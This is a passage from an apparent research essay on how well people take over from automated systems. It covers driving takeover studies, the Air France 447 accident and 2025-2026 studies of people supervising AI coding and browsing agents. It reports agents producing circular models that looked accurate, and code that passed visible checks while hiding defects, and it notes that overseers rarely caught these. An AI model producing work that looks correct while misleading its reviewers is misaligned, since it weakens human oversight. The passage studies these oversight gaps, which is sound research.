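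A quick takeover may also be a poor one. In a talk on these results, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) stressed that the analysis covers how long people took to take over, not how well they drove. They added that averages hide much slower individuals, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. If nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth needs 12, the mean is only 3 seconds, but the tenth driver is the most likely to crash.

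A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, also examines how takeover time affects acceleration, lane position and crash rates. It considers the influence of the road, traffic, level of automation, displays and alerts. Takeover alerts had the largest effect it quantifies, with takeover times about 65% shorter, but alerts are again mainly a remedy for inattention. Neither review sets out to compare drivers who know a kind of event with equally alert drivers who don't, so neither shows how well people drive in situations that are new to them.

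Drivers' accounts show why inattention is hard to separate from the situation. In an interview for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), one driver described a car that gives up control on a country road when it can't see around a right-angle bend. Sharp bends are familiar to experienced drivers, but this driver worried that someone who had stopped watching the road might go over a cliff. The car hands over control at the point where it needs help, after a stretch in which the driver has had no reason to pay attention.

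Delegation has the same side effect. Over a long horizon, a DRL agent asks for help in only a small share of rounds, so the advisor spends long stretches with nothing to do. A real advisor may lose attention and practice during these stretches, although in the theory they are purely a benefit.

### A handover at 35,000 feet

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, left cruising flight at 35,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes. All 228 people on board died (AeroSafety World, 2012). The official account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigators.

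AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the main steps in the accident. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings stopped agreeing. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode that gives pilots less protection against a stall. The captain had left the cockpit shortly before, and the two copilots at the controls made inappropriate inputs that destabilised the aircraft. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it.

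The autopilot did roughly what the agents in the previous section do, and gave up control when its readings no longer made sense. But the fault that made it hand over also left the pilots without a reliable airspeed reading. The simple model of the car and its backup driver assumed that the two had met rare events independently. Here the same fault impaired both the autopilot and the pilots, so even an advisor with broad experience may be least able to help when the agent asks.

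All three causes of poor takeover may have contributed. The pilots didn't mention the warning, perhaps because they didn't take it in, or because they heard it and didn't believe it. Airline pilots also seldom fly by hand at cruising altitude, so they may have lacked practice. And they had to deal with unreliable speed readings and controls that had just started behaving differently, much like the operator whose pipes the agent had rerouted. We can't tell from this sequence how much each cause contributed.

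A single case can show that a handover to trained professionals may end in disaster within minutes, and one way that happens, but not how often. Investigators write long reports about flights that crash, while crews who cope with the same fault get much less attention. The European regulator had analysed cases of iced-over probes before the accident, so the fault was known, though perhaps not to the crew. The case also provides no evidence about an agent that steers towards trouble, because the autopilot didn't seek out the ice.

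### People who take over from AI agents

Software agents now hand people finished or half-finished work every day, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure what people do with it. None of the studies discussed here varies how familiar a situation is to the same person. The nearest substitute is to give the same task to people with different levels of expertise in the field.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave each of 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes and an AI coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, so the agent tended to invent that information from other columns and then "predict" it from the same columns. The result looked about 90% accurate, but that figure showed nothing about whether the model could predict who would leave.

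Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants how their model worked. People with experience in data science scored 51% on average and the others 22%, but experience helped only those who had followed the work. Two experts and no novices noticed that their model was circular. Three of the eight experts scored zero. These three had left nearly everything to the agent, and one of them ran out of time before looking at the final output.

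Participants who were this involved also finished less of the task. Those who understood their work best had completed 30% on average, compared with 76% for the rest. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which left out questions about stages a participant never reached. One expert who understood everything but finished little gave another reason, saying that it is hard to go back into a process once an AI has built all of it. This fits the problem of handing over in the middle of a plan.

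Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured accuracy more directly. They gave 36 people short programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code that passed the visible checks but had a hidden defect, such as a billing function that ignored refunds. Beginners repaired 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. But this comparison is between people of different skill levels, and the tasks were new to all of them. Six of the participants were beginners and seven were advanced.

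The study's strength is that it traced where each attempt broke down. Participants failed to repair 43 of the 71 hidden defects, for these reasons:

| Where the attempt ended | Number of failures |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as running the given example again | 23 |
| Targeted checks, but of the wrong risks | 5 |
| A check that exposed the defect, which the person didn't recognise | 5 |
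| The person recognised the defect but didn't manage to repair it | 4 |

Inattention is a natural explanation for the six people in the first row and for some of those who ran only general checks. It is a poor explanation for the 14 failures in the last three rows, because those people had thought about what might go wrong with this particular task and still couldn't fix it.

Participants rarely realized they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Task-State Governance* (2026) found a similar gap in a study of 37 people who supervised an agent that operates a computer. In trials where the task had drifted, people using an ordinary chat interface were 71% confident on average, but only 45% answered all the questions about it correctly. This overconfidence matters for designs such as Kosoy's timeline method, which rely on the advisor's forecasts.

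An orderly account of the agent's work can add to this false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In the second, people recognised wrong answers only 39% of the time when they saw the agent's steps as a flowchart, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. In the third study, which tested an improved display, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The tasks were everyday, such as comparing ticket prices for an aquarium, so people can misjudge an agent's work even on familiar subjects. These results cast doubt on whether a record of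 an agent's good reasons would keep its advisor well informed.

Reviewers may judge an agent's work better when they check its process as well as its result. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), one of the ten reviews that checked only the agent's output reached the right verdict, compared with four of the eight that also checked its workflow. These numbers are small, and the difference could easily come from more careful people choosing to check more.

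Human involvement doesn't always improve an agent's work. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people who edited an agent's plan sometimes made it worse. Letting them intervene while the agent carried out the plan improved results significantly in only one task, where they could correct a wrong choice of itinerary, a mistake most people can recognise without special knowledge. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they don't leave all their oversight to the end but also set limits beforehand, plan with the agent and watch it work.

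An agent that asks for help has one advantage over the agents in most of these studies, because the person learns from its request that something needs attention. When the code in Dissanayake and colleagues' study visibly failed its checks, participants readily found the fault. They also repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task directly after such a failure, but only one of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so this is weak evidence. A request can therefore probably overcome much of a person's inattention, at least briefly.

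It can't supply knowledge the person lacks. The instructions in Ma and colleagues' study stated outright that the data didn't show who had left the company. Even so, five of the 12 novices and three of the eight experts couldn't say afterwards whether the data included that information.
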